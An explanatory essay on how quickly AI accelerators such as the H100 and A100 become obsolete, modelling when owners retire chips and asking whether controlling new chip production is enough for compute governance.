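# How Fast AI Chips Become Obsolete, and What That Means for Controlling New Chip Production

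## The claim and the assumptions behind it

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models. Companies run them by the thousand in data centres. New designs do more of that arithmetic per dollar and per watt than old ones, so a chip loses value with age even if nothing in it has worn out. How fast that happens matters to governments as well as to the chips' owners. Researchers in compute governance look for ways to oversee AI through the computing power, or compute, that it runs on. The speed at which old chips become obsolete determines how much of that compute a government has to worry about.

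Several proposals rest on the claim that AI chips improve so quickly that older ones stop mattering within a few years. On this view, developers who want to stay at the frontier, meaning among the makers of the most capable models, have to keep buying new chips. A government that limits, licenses, tracks or attaches conditions to new production will therefore control the frontier before long, without having to control the millions of chips already sold. Belfield (2025) makes the claim most plainly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, arguing that top chips are "hard to stockpile" because earlier generations are "quickly out of date in a matter of years or even months", and that a company that loses access to new ones can no longer compete.

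### The chips and their makers

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

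Companies use the chips to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of linked chips process an enormous body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single copy runs on only a few. Inference still adds up because so many people use the models. In June 2023, the compute-governance researcher Lennart Heim estimated that it already made up most of the world's AI compute (80,000 Hours podcast, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). Inference also depends less on the links between chips, so a chip too slow for the largest training runs can still be useful for running models.

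Nvidia names each chip generation after a scientist or mathematician.

| Generation | Main chips | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | P100 | 2016 |
| Volta | V100 | 2017 |
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | 2022 |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200, GB300 | 2024 |
| Rubin | Rubin | after Blackwell |

Analysts also use the H100 as a unit of measurement, expressing the computing power of other chips, or of a whole country's chips, in H100-equivalents.

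Very few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants (most of them in Taiwan) make nearly all the world's AI chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest circuits, and on three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have only one to three manufacturers, with nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

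### Four ways for a chip to be finished

The claim that old chips "stop mattering" is ambiguous because a chip has at least four lifespans, which can end at different times. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the purchase price on its books. Its economic life lasts as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run. Its frontier life lasts as long as developers use it to train or run the most capable models.

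If a cloud company bought a new A100 at the start of 2021 and spread the cost over six years, the chip would be fully depreciated at the start of 2027. Its frontier life is probably already over, but it may keep working well past that date, since the arrival of better chips doesn't wear it out. Whether it keeps earning money depends on demand. In a shortage, customers will pay to use almost any chip, but in a glut it might not earn enough to cover its electricity bill, even while the accounts still list it as an asset.

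That last judgement comes from a March 2025 analysis in which Epoch AI measured chips' frontier life in training. It measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest by training compute when published. Epoch AI counted a design as finished once seven months had passed without such a model, as they had for the A100. For the five finished designs from the V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Models are published weeks or months after training, so the true figures are a little shorter.

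Nothing there supports Belfield's "months". The seven finished designs from before the V100 had a median frontier life of only 2.6 years, so if anything the span has lengthened. But five designs is a small sample for a trend, and in the earlier period developers used a wider variety of chips for their largest training runs.

### From concession to premise

The idea entered the literature in a section on limitations in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which designed a system for checking that nobody breaks agreed rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track every new chip from the factory to its owner. But hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might be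 unable to retrofit or even find them. Shavit wrote that the importance of these chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long-running tendency of chipmakers to double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Shavit offered this only as a tentative hope, and noted that the untracked chips would limit how small a training run inspectors could be confident of catching.

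Heim was more optimistic in the 80,000 Hours interview a few months later. He said that telling Nvidia or TSMC to build a control mechanism into their chips would "cover the majority of our compute". That would be true only once the new chips provided more compute than the old ones.

The fullest case for controlling hardware is by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it has four properties:

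- Detectability. Large-scale AI needs big, power-hungry data centres. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by pulling the plug, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public.
- Quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- Supply-chain concentration. A handful of companies dominate the key steps of production.

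Any chip, old or new, is excludable and quantifiable if a government knows who has it. Chips are detectable when they are in large clusters. Supply chain concentration helps only at the point of manufacture, not after chips have been resold. This is why so many proposals focus on new chips. The international registry that Sastry and colleagues describe would track new chips through reports from producers and resellers. They also discuss a government-run compute reserve, which they say would not affect access to existing compute.

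By September 2024, Belfield was treating Shavit's hope as a premise, introducing it with the word "crucially" and basing a proposed treaty on it. Two later papers estimate how long the turnover would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows over a year for newly designed chips to become a large fraction of all compute. It rates retrofitting old chips as less reliable, since somebody must first locate them through self-reporting, intelligence work or whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a slower estimate for chips that meter their own use, with 18 months to 4 years of development and then another 4 years before enough of them are in place. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because "a large fraction" and "enough" are different targets. But the gap between about one year and four is wide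 for a claim about what happens "within a few years".

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most recent of these papers, in August 2026, and the most cautious about old hardware. Barnett judges that tracking new production, and keeping it concentrated, looks considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold and distributed. But Barnett does not assume that the sold chips will become obsolete, and the comparison is not an argument for controlling production alone. The paper's first policy recommendation is to find existing stockpiles, and the regime Barnett has in mind would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres.

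### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the claim looks like this. Each step answers to a different kind of evidence.

1. The price-performance of AI chips, their computing power per dollar, rises fast. Records of release prices and chip speeds bear on this. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. End points matter a good deal: from the P100 to the H100 the gain was seventeenfold in six years, where the average trend would give about fivefold.
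2. Old chips therefore become uneconomic. The evidence here is what owners do and what customers pay: running costs, data-centre records of failure and retirement, depreciation schedules, and rental and resale prices.
3. New chips therefore make up most of the installed stock, which is all the AI chips that still work, weighted by computing power. This is a matter of counting sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the institute's findings, puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024.
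4. Frontier work needs the new chips. Records of which chips trained which models bear on this, and so does the experience of Chinese developers, whose access to the best chips the United States has restricted since October 2022.
5. Few firms make the new chips, so governments can control production. The structure of the supply chain is the main evidence, along with the record of export controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from a Washington think tank, argues that only a small number of countries would need to coordinate for all cutting-edge chips to carry built-in controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the obvious worry, which is that other countries could build chip industries of their own and end the opportunity.

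Rising price-performance is weaker evidence than it seems that old chips become uneconomic. A better chip on the market gives an owner a reason to buy that one next time, but much less reason to switch off a chip they have already paid for. That decision depends on whether the old chip still earns more than it costs to run, and whether better hardware could use its power supply and floor space.

The step from frontier work to new chips has a different weakness, since "needs" is ambiguous. Developers may be unable to do the work on old chips, or they may only find it more expensive, and a determined government or company can accept the extra expense. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme also assumes the largest models will go on needing ever more compute, and that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that.

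### Obsolescence and dilution

The third premise, that new chips dominate the stock, could be true even if no owner ever retired a chip. Old chips' share of the stock can shrink in two ways, which writers on the subject often conflate. Obsolescence means that owners switch old chips off because they are no longer worth running. Dilution means that the old chips keep running, but owners add enough new ones that the old chips become a small share of the total.

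Suppose a country bought a large batch of H100s before a control took effect and has kept them all in use. Obsolescence would reduce what the country can do with them. Under dilution, the country can still train the same model on those chips as before, and the only change is that other countries can now train much larger ones.

Dilution may be enough if a government only wants to keep a rival well behind the leaders. It may not be enough to stop anyone from training a model above some level of danger, because that depends on the absolute amount of untracked compute rather than its share. Barnett argues that even where most compute is easy to track, the remainder may be large enough for a big secret training run. Algorithmic progress adds to the problem by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each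 year. Even at the low end, an unchanged stock of old chips could train a considerably more capable model each year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building controls into new chips, leaves open whether clusters of chips without them should face extra reporting or a ban.

Dilution also depends on a large, steady supply of new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that compute may not keep growing exponentially past 2030, because by then it would take a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Policy could restrict the supply sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes quotas on the number of high-performance chips that factories may make. A tighter quota would mean that old chips kept their share of the stock for longer.

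## When it pays to switch off an old chip

An owner who has already paid for a chip has reason to keep running it as long as it earns more per hour than it costs in power, cooling, floor space and upkeep.

### The retirement rule

Turning that into a number of years requires an assumption about the price of compute, usually that the market is competitive. If anyone can buy new chips and rent them out, the price of compute settles at the full cost of supplying it on new chips, including the purchase price. Next year's chips supply the same compute for less, so the price falls. The owner of an old chip has to accept the lower price, since customers have no reason to pay extra for older hardware.

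Call p the hourly price the chip earns when it is new, c its hourly running cost, and g the yearly rate at which compute gets cheaper. After t years the chip earns p × e^(−gt) an hour, while its running cost stays at c. The owner switches it off at the age T when the two are equal:

T = ln(p/c) / g

Here g is a continuous rate. If a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, g is ln(1.49), or about 0.40.

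As an illustration, a chip might earn $2.00 an hour when new and cost $0.30 an hour to run. Its owner would switch it off once the price of its compute had fallen by 85%. The number of years this takes is ln(2.00/0.30), or about 1.90, divided by the log of the yearly growth factor in compute per dollar. If compute per dollar doubles every year, the chip lasts 2.7 years. It lasts 4.8 years if the growth is 49% a year, 6.0 years at 37%, and 10.4 years at 20%.

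Halving g, the pace of hardware progress, doubles the chip's life. Doubling the starting price or halving the running cost adds only the time compute takes to get twice as cheap, which is 1.7 years if hardware improves by 49% a year. So an error in the estimated pace of progress usually matters more than an equally large percentage error in the starting price or running cost.

The 49% is Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Across that interval alone, the answer in the example ranges from 3.7 to 6.2 years. The estimate measures peak speed per dollar of purchase price, which is only a proxy for the full cost of useful computing.

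*Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (Whelan, 2002) used a similar model to explain why American businesses retired computers that still worked. In the model, each machine needs yearly support that costs a fixed fraction of its purchase price, and firms retire the machine when its output no longer covers that cost. They retire machines sooner when computer prices fall faster or support costs more. The model also predicts that a computer loses value faster as it nears retirement, which matched the second-hand prices of mainframes. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes a computing cluster built from discarded GPUs, reports the same pattern in second-hand prices for the V100 and A100.

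A lightbulb that lasts exactly ten years loses about a tenth of its value each year, but it gives as much light in the ninth year as in the first. Whelan was mainly interested in how the official statistics missed this difference by counting old computers roughly according to their lost value. When Whelan counted them by what they could still do, the American stock of mainframes in 1997 came out 72% larger, and the stock of storage devices 24% larger. It is easy to repeat the mistake with old AI chips, because a steep fall in their price doesn't measure how much computing they can still do.

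### An H100 in figures

Running an H100 chip costs about $0.58 an hour, according to an estimate that combines several sources. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts under load, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, according to the cloud company Spheron. *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, from another cloud company, CloudRift, gives a market rate of $170 to $200 a month for each kilowatt of data-centre capacity, and allows 4% of the server's $240,000 price each year for spare parts. At $185 per kilowatt, space and cooling cost about $0.32 per chip per hour, and spares cost $0.14. Electricity adds $0.125, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is probably too high for large operators, which get better rates.

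In December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, more than three and a half times the running cost above, and an A100, which draws less power, rented for $1.35. These figures come from Mihir Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, but they don't support its claim that rents for both chips have collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin. Even an H100 rented for only half its hours would average $1.05 an hour, which is still above its running cost. Kshirsagar is more concerned with whether such rents repay the purchase price over five or six years, but that doesn't affect whether to leave the chip on.

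The rule works from any starting date. The second column below applies it from December 2025, with p at $2.10 and c at $0.58, to give the years an H100 had left.

| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Years left for an H100 renting at $2.10 | Whole life of a new H100 that just repays its price | Hourly price it must earn at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 2.8 | $4.09 |
| 49% | 3.2 | 4.0 | $2.87 |
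| 37% | 4.1 | 4.7 | $2.51 |
| 20% | 7.1 | 6.5 | $1.89 |

The last two columns deal with a gap in the simple rule, which treats the starting price p as given. In a competitive market p depends on g. Buyers who expect prices to fall fast will only buy if the chip earns a lot at the beginning. Over its whole life the chip has to take in its running costs plus its purchase price K, here $30,000. Ignoring interest, and with p and c in dollars a year, that means:

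K = (p − c)/g − cT

Solving this together with the retirement rule gives both the chip's life and the starting price. The combined equation is Whelan's retirement equation with interest and physical wear set to zero. Support at $0.58 an hour costs about 17% of the H100's price each year, the same share as in Whelan's best fit for mainframes.

Slower progress still lengthens a chip's life in this version, but by less than under the simple rule with a fixed p. When progress slows from 49% to 20%, a new H100's life rises from 4.0 years to 6.5, while the simple rule would more than double it. If buyers see the slowdown coming, they accept a lower price from the start, which falls to the running cost sooner. If the slowdown is unexpected, chips already in use keep their current earnings and lose them more slowly, so the second column applies and the H100's remaining life rises from 3.2 years to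 7.1.

The rule also treats the old chip's output as fixed, which isn't quite true. Fortune (2025) reports the research firm Alpine Macro's argument that software released alongside new chips also speeds up older ones, including the A100. But if the software speeds up every chip by the same proportion, old chips are no more competitive with new ones than before. The speedup delays retirement beyond the rule's date only if old chips gain proportionally more than new ones, or if demand for the extra output keeps its price up.

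### When power or space runs out

So far the old chip has had no rival for its place. But many data centres have no power to spare, and then every kilowatt an H100 draws is one that a newer chip can't use. The owner has to compare earnings per kilowatt. The old chip's purchase price still doesn't count. The new chip's does, because the owner hasn't paid it yet. Replacement pays when:

(new chip's earnings − its full cost) / its power > (old chip's earnings − its running cost) / its power

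If floor space is the limit, the same comparison works per square metre.

Suppose a full data centre rents out H100s at $2.10 an hour and its owner could replace them with GB200s. A GB200 draws 1,200 watts and an H100 draws 700, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that models the costs of AI hardware. Each GB200 therefore displaces about 1.7 H100s. An H100 earns $1.52 an hour after running costs, so the owner gives up $2.61 an hour for every GB200 installed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning a GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company in July 2026. To justify the switch, each GB200 has to earn at least $4.47 an hour, which is 2.1 times the rent of one H100.

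On paper, a GB200 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100. If rents rose in proportion, swapping H100s for GB200s would pay slightly, but on some work the gain is much larger. SemiAnalysis also measured the cost of running DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At the slowest of three response speeds, the full cost was $0.59 on H100s and $0.082 on GB200s, which implies about eleven times the output per chip. At the fastest, the H100 cost about twenty times as much as the GB200. An owner with spare power would still keep the H100s, because each one clears $1.52 an hour.

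The newest chip's advantage varies with its use, and an owner whose customers want fast responses can do better with an older one. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises up to 25 times Hopper's performance per watt for the GB300, but that is the seller's best case, on a single model. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, a test with another large model, the GB300 cost less than a third as much per token as the older B200 when users accepted slow responses, but about twice as much when they wanted fast ones.

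When a data centre retires an H100, the owner may sell it to somebody with power to spare, which leaves the world's installed stock unchanged. *DumpsterCluster* describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that cost $32,000, including all the other equipment, and ran a model with 70 billion parameters. CITP's note fairly objects that a buyer needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and that the companies that have all these are largely the ones trying to sell. This would matter a great deal if cloud companies sold hundreds of thousands of chips at once, but it matters less for a small cluster, or for a government willing to build a site for the purpose.

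Power shortages can also keep old chips in use. Under the headline *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the cloud company CoreWeave had signed A100 contracts running into 2029, and attributed the old chips' profits to power constraints and legacy infrastructure. This and Kshirsagar's seemingly opposite argument can both be right. A power shortage gives the owner of a full data centre a reason to replace old chips, but it also limits how many new chips can be switched on across the whole market, which keeps the price of compute up. A data centre built for older machines may also be unable to cool the newest ones, in which case its owner can't replace the old chips with them.

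### What cheap electricity changes

If power is plentiful, cheaper electricity lowers c and the chip runs longer. The effect is small for a tenant because electricity is only about a fifth of the $0.58. At a 49% yearly gain, cutting the electricity price from 10 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about three and a half months to the H100's remaining 3.2 years.

The price of electricity matters more to a company that owns its building. The building is a sunk cost, like the chip, so if nothing else could use the space, the only running costs are electricity and spares. These come to about $0.26 an hour, which extends the chip's remaining life to 5.2 years. The remaining life would be 5.9 years if electricity cost 5 cents, and 6.8 years if it were free.

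Expensive power makes it worth switching a chip off sooner. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how American data centres could power themselves, has a baseline of about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas-fired generation. Fuel prices alone move that between 15 and 27 cents. At 21 cents, the same owner would switch the H100 off after 4.2 years. That is less than two years sooner than at the cheap site, about the same difference as if compute per dollar had improved by 49% a year instead of 36%.

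When a data centre has no spare power, the price of electricity doesn't affect the choice between old and new chips, because either would use the whole supply and the bill would be the same. A country with cheap power will therefore keep old chips longer only if it has more power than its new chips can use.

### The argument in 2020

The best-known early version of the obsolescence argument centred on energy. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan and Mann (2020) wrote that the energy costs of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". They estimated that using these chips meant overall costs and slowdowns at least ten times greater than with state-of-the-art chips. They concluded that developing and deploying cutting-edge AI was virtually impossible without the latest hardware,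 and that this gave the United States and its allies an opening for export controls.

*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a short companion brief, put the advantage at a factor of at least 10 over a typical chip's three-year life. Training on a chip specialised for AI, instead of a general-purpose processor, was another 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective. Together, the two factors gave the brief's largest figure, an improvement of up to 10,000 times.

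Nearly all of the saving from the newest manufacturing process came from lower running costs. In CSET's model, a wafer cost $9,346 on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and $16,988 on its newer 5-nanometre one. The newer process fits more circuitry onto each wafer, so a large processor of the same capability cost about the same on both, at $233 on the older process and $238 on the newer. A buyer therefore had to recover the purchase price through lower electricity bills.

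Electricity now costs much less than the chip. CSET's prices were for the bare processor from the factory, and electricity can cost far more than a $238 processor. But Epoch AI estimates that a finished H100, with its memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit margin, sold for $26,000 to $30,000 between 2023 and 2025. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $1,100 of electricity a year, or roughly $3,300 over Khan's three years, which is little more than a tenth of the price. An owner who has paid that much for a chip has a strong reason to keep it working.

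The tenfold figure also compares the cost of making and running chips on old and new manufacturing processes. That is the right comparison for a country deciding whether to build AI on chips from its own outdated factories, but an owner deciding whether to switch off an old chip has already paid for it. Khan also counted any chip made at 16 nanometres or below as state of the art, which includes every Nvidia generation from the P100 onward, so the estimate doesn't measure the difference between an A100 and an H100.

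Such comparisons still appear in newer work, without much of their context. Buteau's *Compute Is Not a Commodity* summarises a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that cites a 33-fold advantage for chips made on leading processes over those made on trailing ones. Buteau warns that the number depends on the reference design, the electricity price and how heavily the owner uses the chip.

For a developer who needs to run a very large model fast and cheaply, however, old chips are about as bad a bargain as Khan and Mann said. The DeepSeek R1 tests found cost gaps of seven to twenty times between the H100 and the GB200, which are only one generation apart. Much of that gap comes from linking 72 chips into a single system, which helps very large models most.

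### When new chips are scarce

The retirement rule assumes that anyone can buy new chips at close to cost, which isn't currently true. Demand still exceeded supply in Epoch AI's November 2026 overview. According to Fortune (2026), supply is slow to catch up because a new factory may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and manufacturers worry about having to pay for it if demand collapses. In a shortage, the cost of a new chip no longer sets the price of compute. Customers who can't get new chips bid for old ones, and the price rises to what the marginal buyer will pay.

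The DeepSeek R1 benchmark illustrates how far the market is from the competitive case. An H100 produces about 2 million tokens an hour on it. If competition had pushed the price down to the GB200's full cost of $0.082 per million, the H100 would earn 16 cents an hour, which doesn't cover its electricity and spare parts, and owners would already have switched it off. Instead, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses $2.40 an hour as the spot price of an H100. Scarcity explains only part of the difference, because the H100 has other work on which its gap with the GB200 is much narrower. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), from a company that sells data on compute prices, calculates that at September 2026 rents even an A100 could run one mid-sized open model more cheaply than an H100. Still, rents this high seem unlikely to last once GB200s are plentiful.

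Rents have sometimes risen as chips aged. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed why an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Ornn's index of A100 spot prices rose 20% between March and September 2026, while the share of listed A100s with a customer rose from 74% to 90%. At a 49% yearly gain, the price should have fallen by 18% over those six months. Under the rule, half a year of shortage delayed the A100's retirement by almost a year.

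If the price of compute holds steady for three years before falling again, every chip in use stays worth running for three years longer, provided it doesn't break. If the price never falls, g is zero and the formula gives no retirement date. Owners then run their chips until the chips fail or cost too much to repair.

Some production controls would cause such a shortage, which is a serious problem for the claim that obsolescence will take care of the existing stock. A rule that only tracks new chips, or adds a cheap security feature to them, leaves the supply unchanged, so old chips lose value on schedule. But a cap on production raises the price of compute, which makes chips outside the controls worth running for longer. Because their owners would not have planned for the cap, the effect would be closer to the larger one for a surprise slowdown than to the smaller one for a slowdown that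 buyers had foreseen.

The rule also applies only to owners who want to make money. At $0.58 an hour each, 10,000 H100s, the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, cost about $51 million a year to run. If the price of compute fell so far that no cloud company would keep them on, a government could still pay to run them for a secret project.

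## Records of chip prices and performance

How long an old chip stays worth running depends mostly on g, the rate at which compute gets cheaper, and estimates of g differ depending on which hardware records are used. Between 2023 and 2025, peak speed per dollar rose by about half each year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has risen more slowly. But when AI agents do long tasks such as writing software, one GB300 can by one estimate replace about 25 H100s, which came out three years earlier.

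### What a dollar buys

Most price-performance trends count each chip design once, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 follows the spending instead. For each quarter, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 designs, and divides by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

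A chip that accounts for half of the spending in a quarter therefore has half the weight in that quarter's average. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both equal about 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second. Without multiplying by the number of bits, a chip would look twice as good just for working on numbers half as long, which are less precise.

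The average dollar spent on chips bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The exponential curve that best fits the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, so performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years (confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year, because most spending went on H100s, whose price barely changed. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, whose share of spending rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to nearly four-fifths a year later.

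| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Spending, third quarter of 2024 | Spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Nvidia's cut-down chip for China) | 0.3 | $3.4 billion | none |
| H100 and H200 | 1.0 | $23.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | 1.8 | none | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | 2.3 | none | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
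| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | $0.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

Spending on the H100 and H200 fell by 97% in five quarters. Buyers had almost stopped ordering them about a year after Blackwell arrived, which is close to what Belfield had in mind. But only new orders fell, and the H100s already in data centres kept running.

The spurts also make it risky to estimate g from a short period of data. The chip in the earlier example, which earns $2.00 an hour when new and costs $0.30 an hour to run, would be worth running for 33 years at the pace of early 2024 but only 2.7 years at the pace of 2025.

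Several features of the series affect how far to trust the 49%. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which few real workloads reach. Apart from the H100 and H200, each chip has a single price throughout, so later discounts don't appear. The prices cover the chip or its module but not the rest of the server. Google and Amazon didn't sell their chips in this period, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay to have them made, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. Much of the TPU's large lead in the table therefore comes from including Nvidia's profit but not Google's, and an outside customer could not have bought computing power at the price shown for the TPU.

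Average performance per dollar also depends on which chips customers buy. The H20 offered about a third of an H100's performance per dollar and accounted for a tenth of all spending in late 2024. When it left the market in 2025, the average rose even though no chip had improved.

Epoch AI's longer trend, which follows individual chip designs by release date, is about 37% a year. The two figures differ partly because they weight chips differently. The trend across designs counts a niche product as much as the H100 and includes a new chip at its release, before anybody has bought many, while the spending series includes it when buyers pay for it. The difference in time period matters at least as much, because the spending series covers only twelve quarters, which contain one change of generation and end just as that change is nearly complete.

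Even within the series, the growth rate depends on how it is measured. Growth from the first quarter to the last was about 40% a year, well below the fitted 49%. The market was small in the first quarter, and an "other" category, which included Google's chips at cost, accounted for almost a third of spending and raised the average. Since 37% falls just inside the confidence interval, the two trends don't really conflict, and any value of g from 35% to 50% is reasonable on paper.

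Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still repeats the older doubling time of 2.5 years, which comes from a study Epoch AI published in 2022, before the H100 was on sale in any quantity.

### Speed, memory and power

A chip can't use its full arithmetic speed if it has to wait for data. To write each token of an answer, a language model reads a large part of its weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth usually sets the speed. Memory capacity limits how large a model fits on the chip and how many users it can serve at once. If the model is too big for one chip, the links between chips matter too.

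Chip prices and performance have not improved together. The table compares an H100 with a GB300, using specifications from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and the prices used in Epoch AI's series.

| | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | about 5,000 trillion | 2.5 |
| Operations per second in the shortest number format | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 15,000 trillion (4-bit) | 7.6 |
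| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 278 GB | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Speed of links to neighbouring chips | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 2 |
| Chips that share the fast links | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| Price in 2025 | $26,000 | about $42,000 | 1.6 |

Memory bandwidth has almost kept up with arithmetic speed at 8-bit precision but has fallen behind at 4-bit. The 4-bit gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because a 4-bit weight takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one. The GB300 at 4-bit can read 4.8 times as many weights per second as the H100 at 8-bit, and do 7.6 times as many operations on them.

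Over longer periods, memory has lagged more clearly behind computing speed. A calculator on a Stanford University course site, using default values from Epoch AI's hardware database, shows bandwidth growing 28% a year for memory and 35% a year for the links between chips. An older analysis on the website of ALLPCB, a circuit-board maker, found that memory bandwidth and capacity each took about four years to double, while computing speed took 2.3 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

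Rated energy efficiency has also improved less than price-performance. A GB200 has the same 8-bit speed as a GB300 and draws about 1.7 times as much power as an H100, so it does roughly one and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100. This is a gain of about 21% a year over the two years between the releases of Hopper and Blackwell. A GB200 provides nearly 1.8 times as much 8-bit speed per dollar as an H100.

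The choice of measure therefore changes the answer, and careful forecasters match the measure to the work the chips will do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI, measures most computing power in bit-operations but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of an AI researcher a company could run.

### Tests with real models

Benchmarks avoid the choice by running actual models and counting the output, but one machine's results can vary greatly depending on how busy it is. A chip that serves many users at once reads the model's weights once for all of them, so it produces more text in total, but each user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. With 1,536 requests in progress, it produced 48,929 tokens a second in total,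 or about 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens a second in total, or about 161 for each user.

InferenceX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, deals with this by testing each chip across its whole range of speeds. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a full run on nearly 1,000 chips, including every main Nvidia model of the previous four years. The chips run open models such as DeepSeek R1 on the software that commercial providers use, and a short mathematics test checks that no configuration has gained speed by producing bad answers. SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token by dividing the full hourly cost of owning each chip by its output.

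Blackwell outperformed Hopper by far more than one would expect from its specifications. It produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second. The lower figure is more useful because a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens a second. A speed of 116 is probably near the limit of what H100s can do with this model. At that limit each H100 serves very few users, so almost any newer chip would look far better.

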